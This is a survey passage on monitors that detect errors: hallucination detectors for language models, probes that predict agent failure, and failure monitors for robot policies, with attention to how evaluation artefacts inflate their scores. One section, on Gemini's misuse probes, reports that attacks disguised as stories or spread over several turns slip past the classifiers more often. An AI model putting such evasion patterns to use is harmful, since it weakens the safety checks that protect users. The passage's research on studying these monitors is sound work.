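Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three types complement one another. However, they also rejected 40.8% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed the same share of the errors. The boxes accounted for most of the improvement over random rejection. The other two monitors rejected another 30.2% of images, of which 18.9% were errors, hardly more than the 18.1% among all the images that the boxes had accepted. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability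 is still too low for safety-critical use.

They also tested the image monitor and the boxes on artificially degraded images. The table converts some of their results into the share of errors and the share of correct answers that each monitor rejected.

| Degradation | Network's error rate | Image monitor: errors | Image monitor: correct answers | Boxes: errors | Boxes: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
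| Slight brightening | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 22% | 20% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

The image monitor usually detected that an image was degraded, but it rejected correct answers about as often as errors. Guérin and colleagues described this mismatch. Dario and colleagues consider so many rejections acceptable if degraded images are rare. Rejecting everything is sensible in strong noise, where the network is wrong four times out of five, but harder to justify in fog, where it is wrong one time in four.

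The boxes did worst in strong noise, where they rejected a much larger share of correct answers than of errors. One likely reason is that they check only the runways the network reports, so they have nothing to check when noise prevents the network from finding a runway.

These measures count every error equally, but some matter far more than others. Ferreira and colleagues contrast missing a pedestrian who is crossing the road with mistaking a tree for a street lamp, which may not change the car's behaviour. They also describe research in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed. They therefore recommend testing a monitor as part of the complete system. One approach is to run the same simulated drives with and without the monitor and check whether it prevents dangerous behaviour.

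## 2023 to 2026: contradictory answers and internal signals in language models

The monitors described so far judge outputs with a fixed form, such as a class, a box or a steering angle. A language model writes free text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can write fluent but false sentences, which researchers often call hallucinations. The probabilities it assigns to its text are hard to interpret, because a low probability may reflect an unusual choice of words instead of uncertainty about the facts.

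Researchers adapted both inconsistency checks and monitoring by past experience to language models. To check for inconsistency, they ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers. They apply past experience by training small classifiers on the model's activations, using answers already marked right or wrong.

### Asking the same question again

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Repeated answers should agree on a fact that was common in the training data, but they will probably differ if the model is making something up.

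Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, used this to check text by GPT-3 without access to its activations or probabilities:

1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0.
2. Generate 20 more answers to the same prompt at temperature 1.
3. Compare each sentence of the main answer with each of the 20 samples.
4. Average the results into a score, where a higher number means less agreement.

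SelfCheckGPT tested five ways of checking a sentence in a model's answer against other answers sampled from the same model. The most accurate method asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, counts "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and averages the results. If six samples support a sentence and 14 do not, its score is 0.7. Another method uses a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions. The method that needs the least computation looks for words that rarely appear in the samples.

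For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Human annotators checked all 1,908 sentences and found errors in 73% of them. For finding these sentences, the best comparison reached an AUPR of 0.934, the contradiction model 0.925, and the best score based on GPT-3's own probabilities 0.875. Guessing would give 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. The best comparison had a wider lead in finding the accurate sentences, with an AUPR of 0.671 against 0.540 for the best probability score and 0.270 for guessing.

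To check one answer, the best version needs 20 extra passages and compares each sentence of the answer with each of them. A passage had about eight sentences, so this takes about 160 comparisons. Much of this work seems avoidable, because using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the scores and human ratings of whole passages only from 0.783 to 0.765.

### Semantic entropy

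Entropy measures how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Calculated over exact wordings, it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group the sampled answers by meaning first. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model decides. The semantic entropy is then

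SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c),

where P(c) is the total probability of the answers in group c. If the model's probabilities are unavailable, P(c) can simply be the share of the sampled answers in that group.

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital ten times, and seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten differently worded answers would also give 2.30, even if they all meant Canberra. The score describes the question as a whole, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag "Canberra" here as well as "Sydney".

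Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The questions came from five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for showing the model several of its answers and asking whether the main one was true.

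Long answers contain many claims, so two biographies of the same person can differ because one describes family and the other work. The researchers therefore split 21 biographies by GPT-4 into 150 claims, for each claim generated questions it might answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Semantic entropy again had a higher AUROC than the two simpler checks they could run on GPT-4.

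The blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), from Farquhar's research group at Oxford, OATML, recommends sampling about five answers. Generating and comparing them takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

Differences between correct answers can cause false alarms. In one test, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The program put them in different groups and flagged the question. A request such as "name a French city" should cause the same problem, because ten different answers can all be right. Grouping can also hide a contradiction. OATML describes a case where the program treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, although the question was which of them encephalitis inflames.

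### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's hidden states, the activation vectors the model computes for each token at each layer. Engineers train it on answers marked right or wrong, as they do the failure predictors for vision systems. They choose which layer and token it reads, often the last token of the answer.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · h + b),

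where h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ converts the result into a probability. For a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the probe has 2,049 parameters. The model computes the hidden state anyway, so a check takes a few thousand multiplications and additions, whereas sampling requires whole new answers.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) finds that much of the complexity of newer single-layer methods is unnecessary if engineers use the logistic regression formula above with a penalty on large weights.

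A probe can also recover information that the model's stated judgement lacks. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), models judged whether candidate answers to planning problems were valid and were right half the time, while linear probes on their hidden states were right 66% of the time. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes probes that read the tokens just after the question and predict, before the model starts to answer, whether it will succeed. These probes predicted success rates less accurately when the model reasoned at greater length, so they may be less useful for models that reason extensively before answering.

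*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) combines the two approaches. Its probes learn to predict a question's semantic entropy from the hidden state of a single answer. They need repeated sampling only for training, and nobody has to mark answers right or wrong. But because they learn to predict disagreement, they will probably also miss errors that repeated answers share.

### Errors that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues set out to detect only "confabulations", wrong answers that change with the random choice of tokens. Farquhar warned in a University of Oxford news release (2024), "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." For example, a model that always says Sydney is the capital of Australia has a semantic entropy of zero.

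In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 sampled answers had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. They tested monitors separately on self-consistent and varying errors, with the same numbers of wrong and right answers in both tests. The table gives the AUROC on a set of science questions. The last column adds a probe on a second language model that reads the first model's answer.

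| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, repeated errors | Probe, varying errors | Probe, repeated errors | Two probes, repeated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.882 | 0.461 | 0.925 | 0.792 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.825 | 0.478 | 0.889 | 0.825 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.876 | 0.543 | 0.858 | 0.747 | 0.812 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.821 | 0.363 | 0.865 | 0.773 | 0.855 |

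Semantic entropy is no better than guessing at detecting repeated errors, and for three of the models it is worse than guessing. This is probably because repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary enough to have more. Probes also lose accuracy on repeated errors but remain useful.

The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. But the second model has to process every answer, which offsets part of the computation the probe saves.

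The problem may grow as models improve. Across nine models of different sizes, varying errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones, a monitor that catches 80% of the varying errors and none of the self-consistent ones would catch 60% of the total. If a larger model makes 50 varying errors and 100 self-consistent ones, the same monitor would catch only 27%.

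### Long answers

A single verdict on a long answer is of little use, because one invented citation may be surrounded by correct statements. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes that score every token as the model writes, to detect invented entities such as names, dates and citations. To get labels, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and mark it as supported or not. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

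The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA probe adds small trainable components to the model's layers. These components can alter the text the model writes unless the training penalises such changes.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
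| Mathematics problems | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes had not been trained on the medical or mathematics data, so their results on that data are evidence that they learned something more general than a list of suspicious names. They also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC within 0.04 of the same-model results. On long answers, probes trained only on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

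Even so, Obeso and colleagues consider the probes too unreliable for production. On long answers, the best ones found about 70% of invented entities but also flagged 10% of genuine ones. If one entity in ten is invented, the probes would flag 70 invented entities and 90 genuine ones in a text with 1,000 entities. The researchers also let a probe stop Llama 3.3 70B and replace its answer with "I don't know" when a token's score was too high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

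Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 80.6% of them but also marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities as unsupported. Looking for invented entities also misses false statements about real people and places, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris."

### Comparing methods on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 17 datasets, including summaries, code and agent tasks that require calling software tools. The full tests were run on two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC of five methods for Llama 3.1 8B. "Probe" is a classifier trained on labelled answers, "token probability" uses the probability the model assigned to its own words, and "contradictions" is the version of SelfCheckGPT that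 uses a model that detects contradictions.

| Task | Probe | Token probability | Contradictions | Semantic entropy | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.737 | 0.625 | 0.685 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.780 | 0.708 | 0.713 | 0.513 | 0.612 |
| Summaries | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.644 | 0.521 | 0.559 |
| Mathematics | 0.833 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 0.509 | 0.664 |
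| Code | 0.712 | 0.638 | 0.554 | 0.666 | 0.588 |
| Tool calls | 0.932 | 0.832 | 0.665 | 0.602 | 0.545 |

The probe scores highest in every row of the table, but not for every model. With Llama 3.2 3B, it scored 0.566 on summaries, while the contradiction check scored 0.700. Token probability is a strong alternative for a method that needs neither training nor extra answers.

Semantic entropy did much worse in Li and colleagues' tests than in those by Farquhar and colleagues. Li and colleagues used five samples instead of ten, and many of their tasks produce long reasoning or code, which is harder to sort by meaning. The results for probes also conflict. A classifier on the last hidden state reached only 0.687 in Farquhar and colleagues' tests, where it had 400 training questions per dataset. Obeso and colleagues had about 25,000 training samples, which may explain part of the difference.

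The comparison probably overstates how well some methods work. Li and colleagues divided each dataset into training and test questions, so the probe was always trained on the task it was tested on. None of the roughly 540 scores in their main results is below 0.50. Many are close to it, so some should have fallen below by chance, and the program may have reversed those that did. In operation, an engineer would need answers already marked right or wrong to know when to reverse a score.

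### Recognising errors or recognising topics

If a model does worse on medicine than on geography, a probe can score well by recognising medical questions. It would then flag correct medical answers and accept wrong geographical ones.

Tests on unfamiliar tasks show some of this dependence. When Tan and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on trivia and tested it on science questions, its AUROC for repeated errors fell from 0.792 to 0.729. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained to recognise true statements in one arithmetic task scored 0.96 on simple factual statements, while probes trained on another arithmetic task transferred poorly. When the prompt included an instruction to judge whether the statement was true, both scored at least 0.96. The probes still failed on harder tasks because the activations for true and false statements overlapped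 too much.

The same problem affects monitors for agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes to predict whether an agent would fail, so that a system could stop hopeless attempts early. For one model in a crafting game, the AUROC was 0.86 after the first round. For another model in a simulated online shop, it rose from 0.591 to 0.896 by the third round. Each figure pools many attempts in one environment, so it may partly reflect differences between tasks.

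Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, studied repeated attempts at the same task to separate the task's difficulty from the failure of individual attempts. In their example, an agent solves one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 attempts. Its AUROC within either task is 0.50, because all ten attempts get the same score.

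On 80,036 recorded attempts at programming tasks, a predictor based only on task difficulty scored 0.945 overall. A monitor that analysed the agent's first five turns scored 0.686 overall but only 0.543 within a task. Its within-task score rose to 0.653 after 20 turns, but stayed at about 0.50 throughout on another collection of attempts by a stronger agent. Early monitors that read hidden states scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task.

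These monitors can still help engineers decide which tasks to attempt. But in simulations with a fixed computing budget, stopping attempts early increased the number of solved tasks only when the AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

### Probes in a deployed model

Google has put probes into the public version of its Gemini model to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that check users' prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. The results don't measure how well a probe detects false answers, but they give an idea of the cost and difficulty of running one.

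The table shows error rates from their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The selected probe averages scores over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and uses the highest average. The simple probe averages over the whole prompt. In the last column, Gemini 2.5 Flash itself reads and classifies each prompt.

| Test | Selected probe | Simple probe | Gemini as classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
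| False alarms, harmless security questions | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses, attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe misses almost every attack in a very long prompt because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If 50 tokens out of 900,000 score 10 and the rest score −1, the average is about −1, but the highest average over ten tokens can be 10.

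The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model classifier. Google's researchers also tried a combination in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide. A second check is valuable because attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 were a short attack, the probe alone would catch about 91 attacks in a million prompts and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

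A probe must also work in a live system, which processes many users' requests together and often uses less precise arithmetic than the system that produced the probe's training data. Both differences slightly change the activations. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found these changes harmless for probes that read the prompt. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes in live systems. The software can run a probe alongside the model only to observe it, or make the model wait for the probe's result so that the probe can stop an answer. If the model waits, engineers must also decide whether it should continue or stop when the probe doesn't respond in time.

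## 2024 to 2026: monitoring robots that act by learned policies

A robot's policy is a network that computes the robot's next actions from camera images and joint positions. The policies in this section learned mainly by imitating recordings of people doing a task. A rollout is one attempt by a policy at its task.

A single robot action is much harder to judge than a classifier's answer, which is right or wrong on its own. A robot may push a block slightly off course and correct the mistake a second later, or small errors may add up until it is in a situation unlike any in its training, where it makes larger ones. Often the failure is certain only when the time allowed for the task runs out.

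Many different actions can also be right in the same situation. A gripper reaching for a cup behind a box can go around the left side or the right. A generative policy, such as one that uses the diffusion technique found in image generators, can learn both routes and pick one at random, so two plans for the same camera image can be far apart even though both would work.

For these reasons, researchers usually judge a monitor on whole rollouts. An alarm at any step counts as correct if the rollout fails and as false if it succeeds.

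### Comparing successive plans

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor that needs a task description and some successful rollouts but no recorded failures. Its first part is for policies that plan several actions ahead, as many do. The policy predicts the next h actions, the robot executes the first k, and the policy predicts again, so the two predictions overlap for h − k steps.

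For example, with h = 16 and k = 8, the policy starts by predicting actions for steps 0 to 15. The robot executes steps 0 to 7. At step 8, the policy predicts actions for steps 8 to 23. Both predictions cover steps 8 to 15, so the monitor can compare eight actions.

The monitor samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the old and new distributions, because comparing single plans would cause false alarms whenever the policy happened to pick different routes. For the robot with the cup, a simple distance is the change in the share of plans that go left. If half the plans go left both times, the distance is 0, although individual plans often disagree. If all the plans went left at step 0 and all go right at step 8, the distance is 1, and the robot may be about to hit the box. Sentinel uses more general statistical distances, which don't require anyone to list the routes.

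The monitor adds up these distances over the rollout:

ηₜ = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dⱼ,

where Dᵢ is the distance at the i-th comparison and j is the number of comparisons so far. It raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a conformal threshold, set in the experiments at the 95th percentile of the final sums in successful rollouts. Adding up the distances makes it possible to detect slight jitter that lasts a long time.

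A policy can also fail consistently, for example by stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. Successive plans then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the failure. Sentinel's second part therefore uses a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. The model receives the images so far as a video, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a lack of progress rarely calls for immediate action.

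In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the consistency check was the only tested method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. In another task, closing a box, the policy's success rate fell from 91% to 41% when the size of the box changed. Monitors that looked for unfamiliar images flagged every successful rollout with the changed boxes. The consistency check accepted 93% of those successful rollouts and caught 99% of the failures. Its overall accuracy in the box task was 96%, but two simpler scores, based on how well the diffusion model reconstructed its own actions, reached 94% and 95%.

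The vision-language model helped most when the robot failed to make progress. In simulations dominated by such failures, the consistency check alone caught 44% of them. The two together caught 93%, but had a false-alarm rate seven percentage points higher. The table shows results for a real robot pushing a chair, from ten successful and ten failed rollouts.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes accepted | Mean detection time |
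|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency check | 80% | 90% | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 100% | 12.9 s |
| Both | 100% | 90% | 9.6 s |

With so few rollouts, one different verdict changes a percentage by ten points. Agia and colleagues also point out that Sentinel is designed to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them. In his dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), Agia still treats inconsistent behaviour and a lack of progress as the two main warning signs.

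### Unfamiliar images and scattered plans

A consistency check can flag an ordinary decision as a problem. If half the robot's plans go left at first and all of them go left once it has started moving that way, the distance between the earlier and later plans is 0.5 even though nothing is wrong. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* and propose FIPER, which combines two other signals.

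The first signal is how unfamiliar an observation is. FIPER passes the policy's internal representation of each observation to two small networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other learns to reproduce the first one's outputs on observations from successful rollouts. It reproduces them less accurately when an observation is unfamiliar, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as a score for unfamiliarity.

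The second signal is the entropy of the proposed actions. FIPER samples many plans from the same observation, sorts the proposed positions into bins and measures how widely they spread over the bins. Suppose a policy proposes eight sideways movements. If four go 10 cm left and four go 10 cm right, they fill two bins, and the entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. If the eight are evenly spaced from 7 cm left to 7 cm right, with one in each bin, the entropy is ln 8, or 2.08. The standard deviation would be higher in the first case (10 cm) than in the second (4.6 cm). Entropy is the better warning sign here because the proposals in the first case fall into two clear options, while those in the second seem to follow no clear plan.

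FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. An unfamiliar scene therefore causes no alarm if the policy has a clear plan. Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. It caught 91% of failures and raised no alarm in 65% of successful runs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.69 for the best earlier method. When either score alone could trigger an alarm, with the same kind of threshold, the monitor caught every failure but raised no alarm in only 5% of successful runs.

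These results use a separate threshold for each time step. Römer and colleagues' proof of a limit on false alarms does not cover that version, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. With a 5% chance at each of ten independent steps, about 40% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one. FIPER's two versions with a proven limit accepted 84% and 87% of successful rollouts but caught only 72% and 59% of failures.

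Römer and colleagues also introduced a measure that gives more credit for earlier alarms, which later work calls time-weighted accuracy. A caught failure gets a credit of 1 − d, where d is the share of the maximum time that has passed at the alarm, and a missed failure gets 0. The measure averages the mean credit for failures with the share of successes that raise no alarm. A monitor that flags every rollout at the first step scores 0.5. A monitor that separates failures from successes perfectly, but only at the last step, also scores 0.5, although its balanced accuracy is 1. FIPER scored 0.65, and the best earlier method scored 0.60.

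### Features of a general-purpose policy

FIPER and Sentinel monitor policies that each perform one task. A vision-language-action model is a policy that follows written instructions for many tasks, including some it was not trained on. Because it constantly receives unfamiliar instructions, a monitor that flags everything unfamiliar would be useless, and collecting examples of failure for every new task would be impractical.

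In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one failure detector on several tasks and tested it on others. Like the probes for language models, the detector uses internal features, in this case from the policy's last layer. A small network converts them into a failure score at each step. For training, people only need to mark whether each rollout succeeded or failed, not when it went wrong. In one simulated benchmark, the features of failing rollouts from different tasks lay in the same region, which suggests that some signs of failure are not specific to a task.

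The table shows the AUROC on unseen tasks in simulation. "Stored features" compares the policy's features with those recorded in successful and failed rollouts. "Consistency" is the first part of Sentinel, run with ten sampled plans instead of the 256 in the original work. Consistency doesn't apply to OpenVLA, which predicts only one action at a time.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE | Stored features | Consistency |
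|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.735 | 0.695 | – |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO | 0.804 | 0.846 | 0.853 |
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.733 | 0.703 | 0.479 |
| π₀ (reproduction), SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.622 |

SAFE was the most reliable of the three but not always the best. It added less than a millisecond per prediction, whereas sampling ten plans made π₀-FAST 2.2 times slower. In a test of 13 tasks on a real robot, however, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.64 on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues suspect that the failures there were too varied to share a pattern.

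They also noticed that the simulator in the LIBERO benchmark stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. A detector that only counted steps would therefore separate failures from successes perfectly. To prevent this, they scored each rollout only up to the length of the shortest one for the same task.

### A clock as a monitor

Römer and colleagues had found a similar problem with scores that add up over a whole rollout, as Sentinel's does. Such scores tend to be higher for failures simply because failures last longer. In *EgoOddball*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) investigated how far this affects published results by replacing each monitor's score with a clock that counts steps and uses no sensor data. They applied the same calibration and alarm rules to the clock as to the monitor it replaced.

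They first ran FIPER's published code on its developers' rollouts and came within 0.05 of the original results on all five tasks. The table compares FIPER with rules based only on elapsed steps, and the last column gives the highest balanced accuracy that any such rule could reach.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, FIPER | Balanced accuracy, clock | Time-weighted accuracy, FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy, clock | Ceiling for balanced accuracy |
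|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 | 0.759 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 | 0.992 |
| PushT | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 | 0.995 |
| Folding a rope | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 | 0.900 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 1.000 |

The clock matched or beat FIPER in balanced accuracy on four of the five tasks. Its lead was clear only on sorting and PushT, because the rope and chair tests had just 20 rollouts each.

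In PushT, every failed test rollout ran to the limit of 38 steps, and almost every success ended earlier. The clock did better than FIPER mainly because it raised fewer false alarms. It caught all the failures and accepted 94% of successes, while FIPER caught 98% of failures and accepted 44% of successes. In a separate check with one fixed threshold setting, only 21% of FIPER's correct alarms in PushT came after the time by which 95% of the successful calibration rollouts had ended, so FIPER does not seem to work like a clock.

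Li and colleagues found the same pattern with Sentinel. In the chair task, successful rollouts lasted 12 to 24 steps and failed ones 40 to 84. The clock's threshold was 22.2 steps, but it could raise an alarm only every fourth step, so it flagged any rollout that reached step 24. It caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. The versions of the consistency check scored 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-4o scored 0.95, but its difference from the clock could easily be due to chance. Across the released test sets that Li and colleagues could evaluate, neither the consistency check nor a vision-language model clearly outperformed the clock.

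Elapsed time is legitimate evidence of failure, since a robot that has taken twice as long as usual is probably in trouble. But a simple timer can give that warning, and it can't detect a cup slipping from the gripper early in the task.

### How well a clock can do

The ceiling in the table follows from the lengths of the rollouts. A rule that uses only elapsed steps raises its alarm at some fixed step τ, and so flags every rollout longer than τ. Let F_S(τ) be the share of successful rollouts that last at most τ steps, and F_F(τ) the same share for failures. The rule accepts a share F_S(τ) of successes and catches a share 1 − F_F(τ) of failures. Its balanced accuracy is therefore

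½(1 + F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)).

If D⁺ is the largest value of F_S(τ) − F_F(τ) for any τ, the ceiling is ½(1 + D⁺).

Take five successes that last 12, 15, 18, 22 and 30 steps, and five failures that last 20, 40, 40, 40 and 40.

| Alarm at step | Successes accepted | Failures caught | F_S − F_F | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 60% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 22 | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 100% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.9 |

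No other step gives a higher value than step 30, so D⁺ is 0.8 and the ceiling is 0.9. If all the rollouts had the same length, D⁺ would be 0 and the ceiling 0.5. A faster policy can make the problem worse, because if successes end earlier and failures stay the same, the ceiling can rise but cannot fall.

A clock calibrated in the usual way may fall short of the ceiling, because calibration doesn't use the lengths of the test rollouts to set the threshold. In the stacking task, rollout length separated failures from successes almost perfectly, but the calibrated clock never raised an alarm.

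Li and colleagues calculated the ceiling for 25 released sets of rollouts from FIPER, Sentinel and SAFE, and found it was at least 0.76 in 21 of them. In the other four, most successful rollouts also continued to the time limit. A high ceiling makes a high balanced accuracy weak evidence that a monitor detects anything other than length, but it doesn't prove that the monitor relies on length.

### Rewarding early alarms

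Time-weighted accuracy was much more robust. The clock never significantly beat FIPER on this measure and was clearly worse for stacking and rope folding, because it raises its alarms late. In the example with ten rollouts, an alarm at step 30 gives balanced accuracy of 0.9 but time-weighted accuracy of only 0.59.

Time-weighted accuracy does not rule out every explanation based on rollout length. A rule that used the test rollouts' lengths to choose the best alarm step could score 0.646 for stacking and 0.570 for PushT, slightly above FIPER's 0.617 and 0.554, although nobody could choose that step in advance.

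FIPER's own scores are also somewhat too high, because its developers chose the window size and threshold type using the test results. When Li and colleagues chose these settings on one half of the rollouts and tested on the other, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average, and by 0.15 for rope folding.

### Comparing rollouts at the same moment

Comparing only rollouts that are still running at a fixed moment also removes the clock's advantage. These rollouts have all lasted equally long, so the clock classifies them the same way and its balanced accuracy is exactly 0.5.

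Li and colleagues did this at a quarter of the maximum rollout length. FIPER scored 0.547 for sorting and 0.601 for stacking, both better than chance. For PushT, it scored 0.533, which could be due to chance, and it did no better later in the rollouts. Its score of 0.669 for rope folding was also uncertain because there were few rollouts. In the chair task, only four successful rollouts were still running, too few for a meaningful score. Sentinel's consistency check scored 0.49 to 0.63 at the same point in PushT.

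The monitor that seems best can also change with the point in a rollout at which monitors are compared. For sorting, Li and colleagues ranked five monitors and the clock by balanced accuracy over whole rollouts and again at the quarter mark. The order reversed for 14 of the 15 pairs. The reversal was less certain without the clock, so it is a reason to test several monitors further rather than choose the one that ranked first at the quarter mark.

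SAFE cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one. This keeps the set of rollouts from changing as shorter ones end, but it discards most of the data. In four of FIPER's tasks, the shortest rollout was only 16% to 24% of the maximum length.

Cutting rollouts also leaves differences between tasks, which can inflate scores, as they did for the language-model agents that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied. The clock gives every attempt at a task the same score, but it can still do better than guessing overall if the robot fails more often at longer tasks. In SAFE's LIBERO data, cutting the rollouts lowered the clock's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.59, while a predictor given only the identity of the task reached 0.84. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors, so their results don't show how much of SAFE's performance comes from differences between tasks.

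### Changing only the stopping rule

To test the explanation directly, Li and colleagues collected 816 new rollouts of the GR00T N1.7 policy on four simulated tasks. They fixed the main comparison in advance and scored the same rollouts twice, so the robot's behaviour was identical in both cases. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every rollout continued to the time limit and 0.965 (95% confidence interval 0.946 to 0.981) when rollouts ended at the first success.

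As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this result is almost inevitable. Every failure runs to the limit, so a clock with any lower threshold catches them all. The threshold comes from the 95th percentile of successful lengths, so it should flag about 5% of successes, and it flagged 7%. The experiment confirms that successes end well before the limit and that the stopping rule alone can make a useless monitor look excellent.

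### What the camera adds

With the same policy, a score that measured how much an image differed from images of successful rollouts had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.76 among rollouts still running at three fixed moments. Rollouts compared at the same moment have all run for the same time, so elapsed time cannot explain this result. The images therefore contained information about the outcome, but the robot's joint positions and recent actions might have contained the same information.

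Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors. The first used only the task and the elapsed time, the second added the robot's state and actions, and the third also added the image score. They fixed the predictors before collecting 416 new rollouts, and scored them at a quarter of the time limit. The predictors' average AUROCs were 0.500, 0.715 and 0.726, respectively. One task had only four successful rollouts still running, fewer than the five their plan required, so they treated the result as inconclusive.

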